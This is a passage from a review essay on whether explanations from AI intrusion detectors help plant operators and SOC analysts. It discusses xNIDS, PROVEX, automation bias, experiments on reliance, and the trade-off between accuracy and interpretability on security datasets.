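False alarms can be too frequent for an operator to act on, even when each one comes with a clear explanation. *Explainable hybrid intrusion detection for SCADA/ICS* (2026), a review of 40 studies of industrial intrusion detection, found false-positive rates between 0.8 and 2.1 percent for detectors that combine several methods. At the lower rate, a detector that checked a plant once a second would produce about 690 false alarms a day if each check counted separately. No operator could walk to a valve that often. Grouping neighbouring alarms would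 reduce the number, perhaps by a lot.

Participants in the study by Mink and colleagues also didn't think rules were necessarily easier to understand than machine learning. An analyst who didn't write a rule might be able to follow every step as it compares eleven network fields with eleven limits, and still not know which attack it is meant to detect. An interpretable model therefore doesn't guarantee that an operator can act on its output either. A one-line note from the rule's author naming the attack might help the analyst more than any explanation method.

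Fung and colleagues report that the barriers in industrial plants include limited data collection and low trust in vendors' technology. An explanation can't replace the data missing because a flow meter was never installed. It might help with trust, and Fung and colleagues recommend interactive pilot projects in which vendors show practitioners how a model works. A pilot would also show operators how often the tool was wrong at their own plant, which is a better reason to trust or distrust it than a persuasive display.

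### From explanations to blocking rules

xNIDS, a system that Wei, Li and colleagues (2023) present in *XNIDS*, makes an explanation actionable by turning it into an instruction for a firewall. It explains alerts from detectors that judge each network packet partly by the packets before it. Most attribution methods look only at the latest packet, so they would miss a slow scan in which no single packet looks unusual.

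1. xNIDS estimates how many recent packets the detector's score depends on. It tries a number, doubles it if the score changes too much without the older packets, and halves it if the score barely changes.
2. It removes packets from one machine or protocol at a time and leaves them out if the score stays nearly the same.
3. It applies a method much like LIME to the remaining packets, with more weight on recent ones. It treats related fields as a group, because a setting that belongs to one protocol means nothing in a packet that uses another.
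4. It turns the most important fields into a rule that a network defence tool can carry out.

The last step, turning the explanation into a rule, is difficult because the rule can be too narrow or too broad. For example, an explanation might identify an address, a port and TCP, the protocol that carries most web and email traffic. A rule that blocks only that exact connection will fail as soon as the intruder opens another, while blocking all TCP traffic would also stop most of the organisation's work. xNIDS handles this by setting a scope for each rule and adding security constraints.

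Wei and colleagues tested the system on four detectors, including Kitsune, and generated rules for four defence tools. They report that its explanations were more faithful and more stable than those of earlier methods. The work is especially useful for detectors whose alerts otherwise consist of a single number.

But a blocking rule based on a false alarm blocks harmless traffic, and a faithful explanation doesn't prevent that, because it accurately identifies the traffic that the detector mistook for an attack. In a network with 1,000 false alarms and 10 real ones a day, converting every alert into a rule would produce about a hundred bad rules for each good one. An analyst would still have to decide which alerts to turn into rules. xNIDS also acts only on the network. At the water plant, it might cut off the computer that was sending commands to the valve, but the valve would stay open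 and the tank would keep filling.

### Highlighting the events behind an alert

*PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) explains alerts from KAIROS, a detector that records events inside a computer, such as a program starting, reading a file or opening a connection, and links them in a graph. These events are easier to understand than packet statistics. KAIROS predicts the type of each event from what came before and marks the event as unusual if the prediction error is large. It groups events into 15-minute windows and raises an alert when suspicious windows involve the same programs or files.

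KAIROS gives the analyst a small graph of the suspected attack. PROVEX adds an estimate of which events most influenced the detector. It selects the 25 most surprising events in each window and searches for the connections that the detector needs to reproduce its high error. In an example from Dhanuka and Rastogi, a web server starts a command shell, which reads a password file and opens an outside connection. PROVEX might highlight the link between the server and the shell because web servers rarely start shells in normal data.

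This explanation identifies a program and a machine, so an analyst can check whether an administrator started the shell for maintenance and, if not, isolate the machine. The explanation is actionable mainly because of what KAIROS records. Unlike an irregularity in packet timing, "a web server started a shell" means something to an analyst before any method has processed it.

Dhanuka and Rastogi describe their system as "deployable", but they had not fully built the dashboard that would show explanations to analysts, so the output consists of data files and diagrams. They also found that standard explanation methods could select different events after a small change in their starting point. Their own method deals with this by estimating how uncertain each connection's importance is, and they write that analysts need to know when an explanation is tentative. But the final report leaves those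 estimates out, so an analyst would see a ranking without learning which parts of it were uncertain.

The evaluation of PROVEX used one attack from a public 2018 dataset and measured faithfulness and the computation required. *Survey Perspective* (Rastogi, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2025), a survey by the same group, describes how SOC analysts struggle with alerts that lack relevant context. PROVEX could plausibly help with this problem, but an hour-long trial with a few analysts would have tested that better than a faithfulness score.

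### Pointing to a component

Researchers at the University of Bristol built a prototype that combines two anomaly detectors with four explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME. It is meant to tell the plant operator which sensor or actuator caused an anomaly, so that staff could inspect one place instead of a system with thousands of components. Flaig reports in *'Explainable AI' could protect critical infrastructure from cyber-attacks* that the system could deliver its explanations as text messages.

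*Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that the two detectors together flagged 40 of 41 attacks in recorded data from the SWaT testbed. This is a good detection result, but it doesn't show that the explanations pointed to the right component. In other researchers' tests on data from the same plant, SHAP and LIME often ranked the wrong component first. In the tank example, a system built on these methods could send a clear, confident text message about the level sensor.

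The Bristol researchers are also developing a score for the "perceived correctness" of explanations, which sounds like it measures how plausible they seem. A better test would be to force open a valve on a testbed, give operators the explanation, and record where they go first.

Sarad Venugopalan, one of the researchers, told Flaig that hand-written rules are practically impossible for large systems because the number of possible states grows so quickly. Thirty-two on-off sensors have about 4.3 billion combinations (the article prints 4.3 million). That is a good reason not to list every state, but engineers rarely need to. The rule for the water tank uses three readings and stays the same no matter how many sensors the rest of the plant has.

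None of these three systems appears to have been tested with working operators or analysts, so it is still unknown whether any of them changes what people do. The published evaluations of xNIDS and PROVEX use detectors and recorded attacks, and the Bristol team said it hoped to deploy its prototype with industrial customers.

### Fitting explanations into existing work

That lack of field evidence is common. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 core studies of tools that filter, rank, connect or summarise alerts, and graded the evidence by its source. Only a small subset of the studies reached the top grade, which requires evidence from real operations. Tests on public datasets like the one PROVEX used fell into the second grade. Such a dataset stays the same while a researcher improves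 a tool, so it doesn't test how the tool copes with the staff changes, new software and queue of other alerts in a working SOC.

Few industrial detectors explain their decisions. The 2026 review of industrial intrusion detection found that only two of ten recent studies implemented an explanation method. Eight of the ten used information about the physical process, but very few used the content of the commands sent between control computers and equipment. An operator at the water plant would badly want that evidence. The level readings can show that the valve is probably open, but a recorded command to open it, sent at 2 a.m. from an unfamiliar laptop, would show that someone probably opened it on purpose.

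That evidence is usually split between teams. The control room has the level readings and the SOC has the network records, and each may use software from a different vendor. In *Frontline responders*, Asiri, Arunasalam and colleagues (2025) argue that industrial security needs to rethink its indicators of compromise, the signs defenders use to recognise an intrusion. A SOC analyst would see an unfamiliar file on a server as one of these signs, but the file gives a plant operator no reason to close a valve.

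*Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from the three-year, 15-partner European project EXPLAIN, describes further obstacles in factories and plants. Most explanations suit technical experts, whereas operators think in terms of causes and effects. Operators also often see the detector and the explanation method as a single system, so if SHAP attributes a real attack to the wrong sensor, they may conclude that the alarm was false. Letting operators correct the system may not help immediately, because retraining a complex model can take hours or days. An operator who reports a mistake may see it again during the same shift.

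An explanation that recommends a response also has to agree with existing procedures. Many SOCs keep *playbooks*, which set out approved steps for each kind of incident. One participant in the study by Mink and colleagues doubted the value of suggested actions because leadership at that SOC regularly reviewed its playbooks, and a tool's advice might duplicate or contradict them. A tool could avoid the conflict by linking its diagnosis to the relevant playbook page. That would work better for a stuck valve, which the plant has probably dealt with before, than for an attack that nobody anticipated.

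An operator also needs the authority to act. SANS reports that delays in real incidents and exercises often come from uncertainty about who leads the response and who may isolate a control system. The operator at the water plant might have an accurate explanation and have confirmed that the valve is open, with twenty minutes left to act, but take ten of those minutes to reach a supervisor who can approve closing the plant's supply. The utility could prevent this delay by authorizing the operator on shift in advance to close the hand valve.

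## Whether explanations improve human decisions

An explanation can be faithful to the model and still make a decision worse. For example, it might name a valve for the operator at the water plant to check and persuade the operator to shut off the supply because of a false alarm. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to compare the decisions people make with and without explanations.

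Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's correct outputs and overriding its wrong ones. Many evaluations of explanations instead ask people whether they trust the system (are willing to rely on it), like its explanations, or understand how it works. Trust, satisfaction and understanding can all rise while decisions stay the same or get worse. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, notes that people may also rely on a system too much by mistake or to avoid responsibility. An analyst at the end of a long shift may accept every verdict from a tool they distrust.

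Automation bias, or relying too heavily on a machine's output, can lead a guard to act on a false alarm, or to overlook an intruder on the screen because the software raised no alarm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct the system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

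The opposite failure is *unwarranted rejection*, or overriding a correct output. According to In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, people working with a highly reliable system often do worse than the system alone. For example, an operator who has dismissed forty false alarms in a week may also dismiss a real one.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that tests should measure how well people catch errors together with how well they leave correct output alone. A test that measures only one of these is easy to pass, because someone who rejects every alert will catch all of a detector's false alarms, and someone who accepts every alert will never dismiss a real attack.

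### How accuracy can rise while people catch fewer errors

For a decision with only two possible answers, such as whether an alert is real, final accuracy depends on three numbers:

accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·o

Here p is the share of outputs the model gets right, a is the share of correct outputs that people accept, and o is the share of wrong outputs that they override. With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong output always gives the right one.

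Suppose a model is right about 900 of 1,000 alerts, so p = 0.90. Suppose also that without explanations, analysts accept 90 percent of its correct outputs and override 50 percent of its wrong ones, and that with explanations, they accept 97 percent of the correct outputs and override 30 percent of the wrong ones.

- Without explanations: 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 86 percent
- With explanations: 0.90 × 0.97 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 90.3 percent

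With explanations, the analysts accept 63 more of the model's correct outputs, but they catch only 30 of its 100 errors instead of 50. The explanations make the model more convincing whether or not it is right. Because it is usually right, the analysts still make 43 more correct decisions overall.

The model alone would have been right 900 times. The analysts made its decisions less accurate when they had no explanations, and added three correct decisions per thousand when they did. A utility that cared only about accuracy could stop paying for the review and lose almost none. But if it employs the analysts to catch the model's errors, the explanations have made them worse at doing so.

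Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. In this example, explanations do more harm than good if missing a model error is more than about three times (63 ÷ 20) as harmful as rejecting a correct output. The ratio could easily be higher for an undetected intrusion. The trade also changes as models improve. A one-point rise in a makes up for a nine-point fall in o when p is 0.90, and for a 99-point fall when p is 0.99. At 0.99, almost anything that makes people agree with the model more often will therefore raise accuracy.

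### Experiments with security alerts

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in an experiment in which 57 people audited 20 alerts from an intrusion detector for drones. A third saw only the detector's verdicts, a third also had a dashboard of explanations such as SHAP attributions and counterfactuals, and a third could get the same information by asking a chatbot. The detector was wrong about six of the 20 alerts, and the researchers chose the alerts so that its confidence did not indicate which six.

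| Measure | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Agreement with the detector | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Kept a correct first judgement when the detector was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

People with explanations scored only slightly above the 70 percent they would have scored by accepting every verdict. If participants either accepted or rejected each verdict, the first two rows imply that explanations raised the share of correct verdicts accepted from about 76 to 93 percent. The share of wrong verdicts overridden would have stayed near 30 percent with the dashboard and fallen to about 20 percent with the chatbot. Nearly all of the improvement would then have come from participants agreeing with the detector more often.

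Participants rated the chatbot's explanations as slightly more useful than the dashboard's, but made slightly worse decisions with the chatbot's. All the participants had some experience with AI, but Nguyen and colleagues did not require experience as drone operators or security analysts. A detector that gets 30 percent of its alerts wrong may also affect people differently from one that gets 1 percent or 99 percent wrong.

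The best evidence about professionals comes from a randomised trial at Microsoft, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). It tested the company's AI agent with 167 security analysts, who each sorted 25 suspicious emails that Microsoft employees had reported. A control group of 52 worked without the agent. Another group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts, could open a file with its reasons, and knew roughly how often it was right. The agent had made no errors on these emails, so Bono added two errors to each queue by changing the agent's verdict and reasons.

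| Emails in each queue | Correct without the agent | Correct with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 19 harmless, agent right | 65% | 86% |
| 4 malicious, agent right | 82% | 88% |
| 1 harmless, agent wrong | 52% | 46% |
| 1 malicious, agent wrong | 83% | 54% |

By these figures, accuracy over the whole queue rose from about 68 to 83 percent, but accuracy on the two emails the agent got wrong fell from 67.5 to 50 percent. The agent alone would have scored 92 percent. The drop on the malicious email is the most worrying, because the agent's false reassurance led many analysts to clear it when most of the control group recognised it as dangerous. For these emails, Bono used reasons that would fit a harmless message, so the explanations were plausible but false.

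The trial can't show how much of this effect came from the reasons and how much from the verdict. Some analysts may never have opened the file, and the two groups also saw their emails in a different order. Bono nevertheless endorses Microsoft's practice of closing emails without human review when the agent calls them harmless, because analysts usually agree with the agent anyway. This would save a lot of time, but it would also miss every dangerous email that the agent calls harmless. Analysts who saw the agent's false reassurance still caught 54 percent of those emails.

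Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four styles of explanation. Participants were 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. Each classified 16 simulated alerts, four with each style, as real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives. One style, a hybrid, showed a confidence bar and let people open written reasons underneath.

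| Style | Accuracy | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) | Trust (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 54.2 |
| Written reasons | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 62.7 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 71.4 |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 77.9 |

The study measured decisions, and half the participants were analysts, but it had no condition without an explanation, so its results may help designers choose a style of explanation but not decide whether to include one. Rajhans also doesn't report how often the AI was right, so readers can't tell whether people caught more errors with the hybrid style or just agreed with the AI more. The trust scores, which Rajhans calls "trust calibration", come from a questionnaire, so a higher score doesn't mean that people were better at judging when to trust the AI. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, and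 describes the resulting design advice as preliminary.

Two of Rajhans's observations fit the drone experiment. Novices sometimes accepted written reasons uncritically, much as people seem to have done with the chatbot. The counterfactual display, which let people move sliders to see what would change the AI's decision, made them spend longer examining each alert but was also the most tiring style to use.

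*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri et al., 2025) tested an assistant that picks out the information most relevant to an alert. Thirteen people, only one of whom had used an intrusion detection system before, classified four alerts in each of three conditions. They got 34 of 52 decisions right when they saw all the information, taking 187 seconds per alert, and 45 of 52 when they saw only the assistant's selection, taking 142 seconds. The biggest gain was on a difficult type of false positive. Seven of the 13 participants classified it correctly with the selection, and none did with all the information.

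The study tested decisions, but its participants were not working analysts. They seem to have had SHAP explanations in every condition, so the study did not compare having explanations with having none. Participants did better when they had less to read. Their average trust in the explanations fell slightly, from 5.23 to 4.95, even as their accuracy rose, so choosing a display by surveying trust would have meant choosing the worse one. In the third condition, they could add information to the assistant's selection, and accuracy fell back to 34 of 52. That condition always came last, so tiredness may partly explain the drop.

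In *Explainable AI for Intrusion Detection Systems*, Durojaye and Naiseh collected only opinions. They showed nine experts a detector with LIME explanations and asked them to rate it. Three were academics, three were machine-learning engineers, two answered questions on a programming forum, and one was a cybersecurity engineer. None took part as a working SOC analyst. Six said they trusted the model based on its explanations, and five said they might use it to make decisions.

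Five also judged the model reliable in response to the statement "I can count on it to be correct all the time". The detector was about 99 percent accurate on test data, so anyone who fully agreed was relying on it too much. The evaluation counts such answers as success, although an expert who had noticed the model's mistakes would have had to disagree with the statement.

### Control rooms and police work

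Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, ran an experiment with 47 people in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. Some had an AI system that detected abnormal conditions and recommended procedures, and the rest worked without it. The system improved performance and reduced workload. Abbas and colleagues also report that, in the scenarios they considered, it improved situational awareness, an operator's grasp of what the plant is doing and will do next. But they warn that the system could reduce awareness and lead people to rely on it too much.

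That warning matters because a simulated emergency is over quickly, while an operator who follows good recommendations for a year may become less able to cope when one is wrong. The experiment also doesn't show what explanations contributed, because it compared a whole support system with no such system. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026) asked maritime professionals about explanations in scenarios where an AI assistant helped ships avoid collisions. They valued the support but worried about over-reliance and loss of expertise. The survey measured their attitudes, not whether they would have avoided a collision.

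The evidence from policing is discouraging. In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues, 2025), 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 members of the public chose areas for police patrols with advice from an AI assistant. They saw no explanation, a written one, a visual one or both. No type of explanation improved appropriate trust on any of the study's measures. The officers who saw both kinds reported more trust than the others (about 61 compared with 41, on a scale from −100 to 100) but did not make better decisions.

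Only 12 officers were divided among four conditions, so the comparison between conditions is very weak. The larger group gives better evidence, but the researchers had decided in advance which areas counted as correct, and the AI was right in only half the rounds. The explanations may not have contained anything that could have revealed a wrong recommendation. Twelve of the public participants said that when an explanation was hard to follow, they accepted the AI's answer because checking it was too much work.

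Volunteers in an online experiment may take less care than people whose jobs depend on the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The evidence for it was much weaker when experts did tasks that matched their real work, so SOC analysts may not behave like online volunteers. But many participants in the Microsoft trial accepted the agent's false reassurance, even though they were professionals doing a familiar kind of task and their pay depended partly on accuracy.

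### Why explanations can work in both directions

An explanation gives people information they can use to check an output, but it also makes the system look competent. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tried to separate these effects with an online experiment in which 200 people classified prices with help from an AI system. Finding the system more transparent was directly associated with being less likely to abandon a correct judgement for wrong advice. But people who found it more transparent also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the result, and both were associated with accepting more wrong advice.

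These links come from a statistical model of how people's attitudes related to their behaviour, which is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of groups. Pricing errors also don't endanger anyone. Still, the finding would explain why explanations help in some experiments and hurt in others, since the result may depend on which effect is stronger for a given task.

In one of three studies in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), showing people the AI's prediction made them more accurate, but adding an explanation only made them more confident. In another, explanations did best both at getting people to accept correct predictions and at helping them recover from wrong ones. A utility therefore can't assume a display that worked for fraud alerts will work for pump alarms.

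Experiments by Zhang with members of the public suggest that people rely too much on AI, especially when decisions are hard and after repeated use. Feature-based explanations did not solve the problem. Hard decisions and repeated use are both common in security work, where analysts see the same tool's verdicts all day and need the most help with ambiguous cases.

### What the pooled results show

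*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). Explanations made no statistically significant difference to either comparison.

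Explanations could have changed people's decisions even if the average effect was near zero. If they led people to accept more correct outputs and also more wrong ones, the two effects could cancel out. Most of the experiments were also outside security, in areas such as medicine and image classification, so the average is weak evidence about any one kind of alert.

More useful for security teams is the finding that the result depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people classified birds with 81 percent accuracy and the AI with 73 percent, and together they reached 90 percent. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55 percent accurate and the AI 73 percent, but together they reached only 69 percent. Vaccaro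 and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update in *AutoAnalysis*. The update covers only generative AI and combines 1,955 results from 420 papers, which AI agents found and read. Human-AI combinations again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people or AI alone (g = −0.35). This time, however, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone.

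This is the strongest general evidence in favour of explanations, but it doesn't show that they help people catch errors. Explanations that only persuaded people to agree with a good AI system would produce the same gain, as in the invented case. The experiments with explanations may also have differed in other ways from those without. Vaccaro and colleagues call the comparison exploratory and say it can't establish a cause.

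### Rules that rely on a human overseer

The EU's AI Act requires providers to let overseers interpret a high-risk system's output and stay aware of automation bias. The experiments suggest that a provider could meet both requirements and still leave overseers worse at catching errors. The analysts in Bono's study knew that about one in twenty of the agent's "harmless" verdicts was wrong, yet nearly half of the analysts accepted the wrong verdict planted among them. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out that a person can remain responsible for a final decision while the system shapes the attention and confidence that go into it.

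A second reviewer helps less if the same explanation can mislead both. The Act generally requires two people to confirm a remote face match before anyone acts on it. If each reviewer independently rejects half of all wrong matches, both will accept a wrong match 25 percent of the time. If a persuasive explanation cuts each reviewer's rejection rate to 30 percent, that figure rises to 49 percent. It could be higher in practice, because two people who see the same misleading explanation are likely to make the same mistake.

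A regulator or buyer could ask for a and o separately instead of accepting a single accuracy figure or a user survey. Measuring them requires known errors. A detector that is right 99 percent of the time makes only about 100 mistakes in 10,000 outputs, and some of those may go unnoticed. Planting errors, as Bono did, is much quicker, and about 100 would be enough to estimate o to within roughly ten percentage points. A control room should plant them in a simulator, since an operator who believes a planted alarm could shut down a real pump.

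### Designs that help people catch errors

The most promising change is to tell people where a system fails. *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) found that participants performed better together with the AI when they were given an explanation of one specific weakness. A water utility could tell its operators, for example, that its detector often raises false alarms in the hour after a pump restarts. Unlike an attribution for each alarm, this gives operators a reason to doubt particular outputs. The approach works only for known weaknesses.

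Designers can also make outputs easier to check. According to earlier research described in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance only if they make checking the AI's advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. The paper also describes an experiment in which explanations made people trust both correct and incorrect suggestions more, while links to sources helped them accept the correct ones and reject the incorrect ones. For a camera alert, the equivalent of a source link would be a button that plays the original footage from a second angle.

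A display can also leave out the verdict. ContextBuddy showed participants evidence for and against each type of attack and left the conclusion to them. The study didn't compare this with a version that gave a verdict, so the effect of leaving it out is unknown. Another option is to divide the work, giving the AI the parts it does best and people the rest. Vaccaro and colleagues found that this was associated with better results, even compared with the better of human or AI alone, but this evidence is also exploratory.

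*Cognitive forcing* makes people think before they see or accept the AI's answer, for instance by asking for their own judgement first. Researchers have found that it can reduce over-reliance, but Singh and colleagues note that it can also cause under-reliance, especially among experienced analysts who distrust AI. People tend to dislike interfaces that slow them down, and a SOC that receives a thousand alerts a day couldn't add this step to every alert. It could reserve the step for decisions that would do serious harm if the AI were wrong, such as disconnecting a hospital from the network or closing an alert about a safety controller.

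## What explainability costs in accuracy, speed and money

People who object to explainability on practical grounds usually treat three claims as one: interpretable models catch fewer attacks, post-hoc explanations take too long to compute, and explainable systems cost more to build and run. These claims apply to different systems. Adding a SHAP display to a neural network leaves its accuracy unchanged but takes extra computing time, while a short rule list needs no explanation software but may miss attacks.

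### Whether interpretable models detect less

Khan, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI-based Intrusion Detection System for Industry 5.0*, take the common view that there is an "inherent trade-off" between performance and explainability. They write that self-explaining models perform very poorly on data with many inputs, but give no figures for this. They also list random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, as self-explaining, though most researchers consider them opaque.

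Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data with inputs that are already meaningful, such as a flow rate or a count of failed logins. Her main example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent. But because the team could interpret its models, it found errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. Fixing these improved the predictions significantly, and the most accurate models were simple ones.

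That is one researcher's account of her own project, but Jacobs and colleagues likewise found faults in security models by inspecting them.

The disagreement is partly about what "interpretable" means. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) finds no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but concedes that there is almost always one between accuracy and sparsity (using few inputs or rules), especially for extremely small models. This matters because operators can follow only short lists of rules.

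The explainable boosting machine is one way to keep accuracy. It adds up a separate effect for each input, and a person can inspect each effect as a curve. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes its accuracy as comparable to that of leading opaque models. But like LIME's weighted sum, it misses the effect of combinations, such as a full tank and a running pump, unless its designers add a term for the pair.

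Broader comparisons suggest that the trade-off exists but is far from universal. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's publication, describes tests on nearly 100 standard datasets in which a more explainable model matched the opaque one on almost 70 percent and presumably did worse on the rest.

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, trained eight types of model on two public-policy tasks: predicting which students would fail and which houses would sell for at least $645,000. On both tasks, the best opaque and best interpretable models were within about one percentage point of each other in overall accuracy. But schools could tutor only a quarter of students and assessors could inspect only a quarter of houses, so the researchers also measured precision among the top-ranked 25 percent. The best models of each kind tied at 77 percent for students, but for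 houses the best opaque model scored 85 percent and the best interpretable one 78 percent. A SOC that can investigate only its highest-ranked alerts faces the same limit, and a vendor's overall accuracy figure could hide such a gap.

Bell and colleagues also surveyed 336 people who worked in education or property. On average, they were no better at predicting an interpretable model's output than an opaque one's. Many of those who saw a decision tree assumed the input at the top was the most important, whether or not it was. A utility that gives up accuracy for a simpler model should therefore check that its operators understand the simpler model better.

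The case for opaque models is strongest in video, because nobody can write a short list of rules about single pixels that separates a handgun from a bag of crisps. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that designers can build some forms of interpretability into these models without losing accuracy.

### Comparisons on security data

| Data | Best opaque result | Simpler model | Measure |
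|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15, network traffic | 95.3% (random forest) | 89.6% (decision tree) | Accuracy |
| CICIDS2017, network traffic | Above 0.99 (tree ensembles) | 0.95 (logistic regression) | ROC-AUC |
| SWaT, water treatment | 0.93 (neural network) | 0.97 (linear regression) | F1, lenient version |
| SWaT, water treatment | 0.05 (neural network) | 0.16 (linear regression) | F1, strict version |

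The first result comes from *Enhancing cybersecurity with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), whose decision tree could be fifteen levels deep, with up to 32,768 end points. A person could follow the fifteen tests behind one alert, but not the whole tree, and a tree small enough to read in full would probably have scored lower.

*Explainable AI for Intrusion Detection* (Al-A’athal and Abu Al-Haija, 2026) reports ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless event. The paper's detectors were worse at recognising rare attacks than common ones, so a high average score is weak evidence that they would catch an unusual intrusion.

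The gap was smaller on a third network dataset. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (Tolay, 2026) compared four detectors on traffic from 105 internet-connected devices. XGBoost, which builds many small trees that each correct the errors of earlier ones, performed best overall, while a random forest raised the fewest false alarms. Tolay concludes that a single compact tree may remain competitive with larger models.

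The water-plant results come from *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (Yugay, Cui and colleagues, 2026). Its linear model predicts each reading as a weighted sum of recent readings and raises an alarm when the prediction is far off. The model beat all six neural detectors on SWaT by both measures. F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of anomalies found, and a perfect score is 1.

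This result has precedents, although raw sensor streams might seem to need deep learning. Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, found that simple methods matched or beat leading neural detectors on standard benchmarks. They also found that linear imitations of trained neural networks performed about as well as the networks themselves. Older statistical methods were also better at detection than neural networks in the tests by Fung and colleagues and by Blakely.

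Neural networks still do better at some tasks. In Yugay and colleagues' tests on single data streams, a neural network called KAN-AD scored 0.77 on anomalies in the shape of a signal, while the linear model scored 0.48. One such anomaly might be a motor current that stays within its normal range but rises in an unusual curve at start-up.

Records of past incidents can also improve detection more than a complicated model does. Zhong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection*, trained a small neural network on labelled anomalies. Its average score was 39 percent above the average for methods trained only on normal data. The network is opaque, but its advantage came mainly from the labels. A plant with good incident records could therefore try training an interpretable model on them, although records of old attacks may not help it detect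 a new kind of attack.

A linear model can also be hard to follow. If it predicts each of SWaT's 51 sensors and actuators from the last ten readings of all 51, it has about 26,000 weights. An engineer can calculate exactly how each reading affected a prediction, but an operator can't take in the whole model.

### Why near-perfect scores say little

The network results deserve less confidence than their precision implies. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that the software that produced CICIDS2017 split some connections wrongly and mislabelled others. Researchers have published a corrected version, but Al-A'athal and Abu Al-Haija used the dataset under its original name. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) finds methodological flaws in most widely used intrusion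 datasets and links them to poor performance on working networks.

Duplicates are one such flaw. Tolay found that 54.8 percent of the valid rows in the device dataset, CICIoT2023, were exact copies of other rows. If a researcher splits the rows at random into training and test data, copies of the same row can end up in both, and a model can classify much of the test data correctly by memorizing the training data. Tolay removed the duplicates first.

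The mix of traffic in that dataset is also unrealistic. Only about 2.3 percent of its original rows are harmless, so a program that labelled everything an attack would be nearly 98 percent accurate. On a real network, where almost all traffic is harmless, the same program would be wrong almost every time.

A model can also learn quirks of laboratory data instead of signs of an attack. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) describes a study in which classifiers could reach high accuracy on a popular dataset using only the destination port, the number that identifies the service a connection is meant for. In another study it describes, four classifiers that were nearly perfect on one dataset did no better than chance on others. An opaque model's six-point advantage on a single dataset may therefore disappear when a city installs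 it.

Scores for industrial detectors have a different problem. The lenient F1 in the table uses *point adjustment*, which gives a detector credit for a whole attack if it flags any moment of it. Suppose a recording has 100,000 seconds of normal operation and ten attacks of 600 seconds each. A program that flags 1 percent of seconds at random will almost certainly hit every attack at least once, and so get full credit for all ten.

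- Seconds credited as correct: about 6,000
- False alarms: 1 percent of 100,000 = 1,000
- Share of flagged seconds counted as right: 6,000 ÷ 7,000 ≈ 86 percent
- F1: about 0.92

That is almost as good as the best neural network's score on SWaT. The strict version counts each attack once and requires an alarm within five time steps of its start, which lowers the linear model's score from 0.97 to 0.16. Although the linear model scored higher than the competing models, it was far from ready to protect a plant.

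A utility could compare the two kinds of detector fairly by adding realistic attacks to a copy of several months of its own data, running both detectors on it, and counting how many attacks each finds at the same false alarm rate.

### How long explanations take

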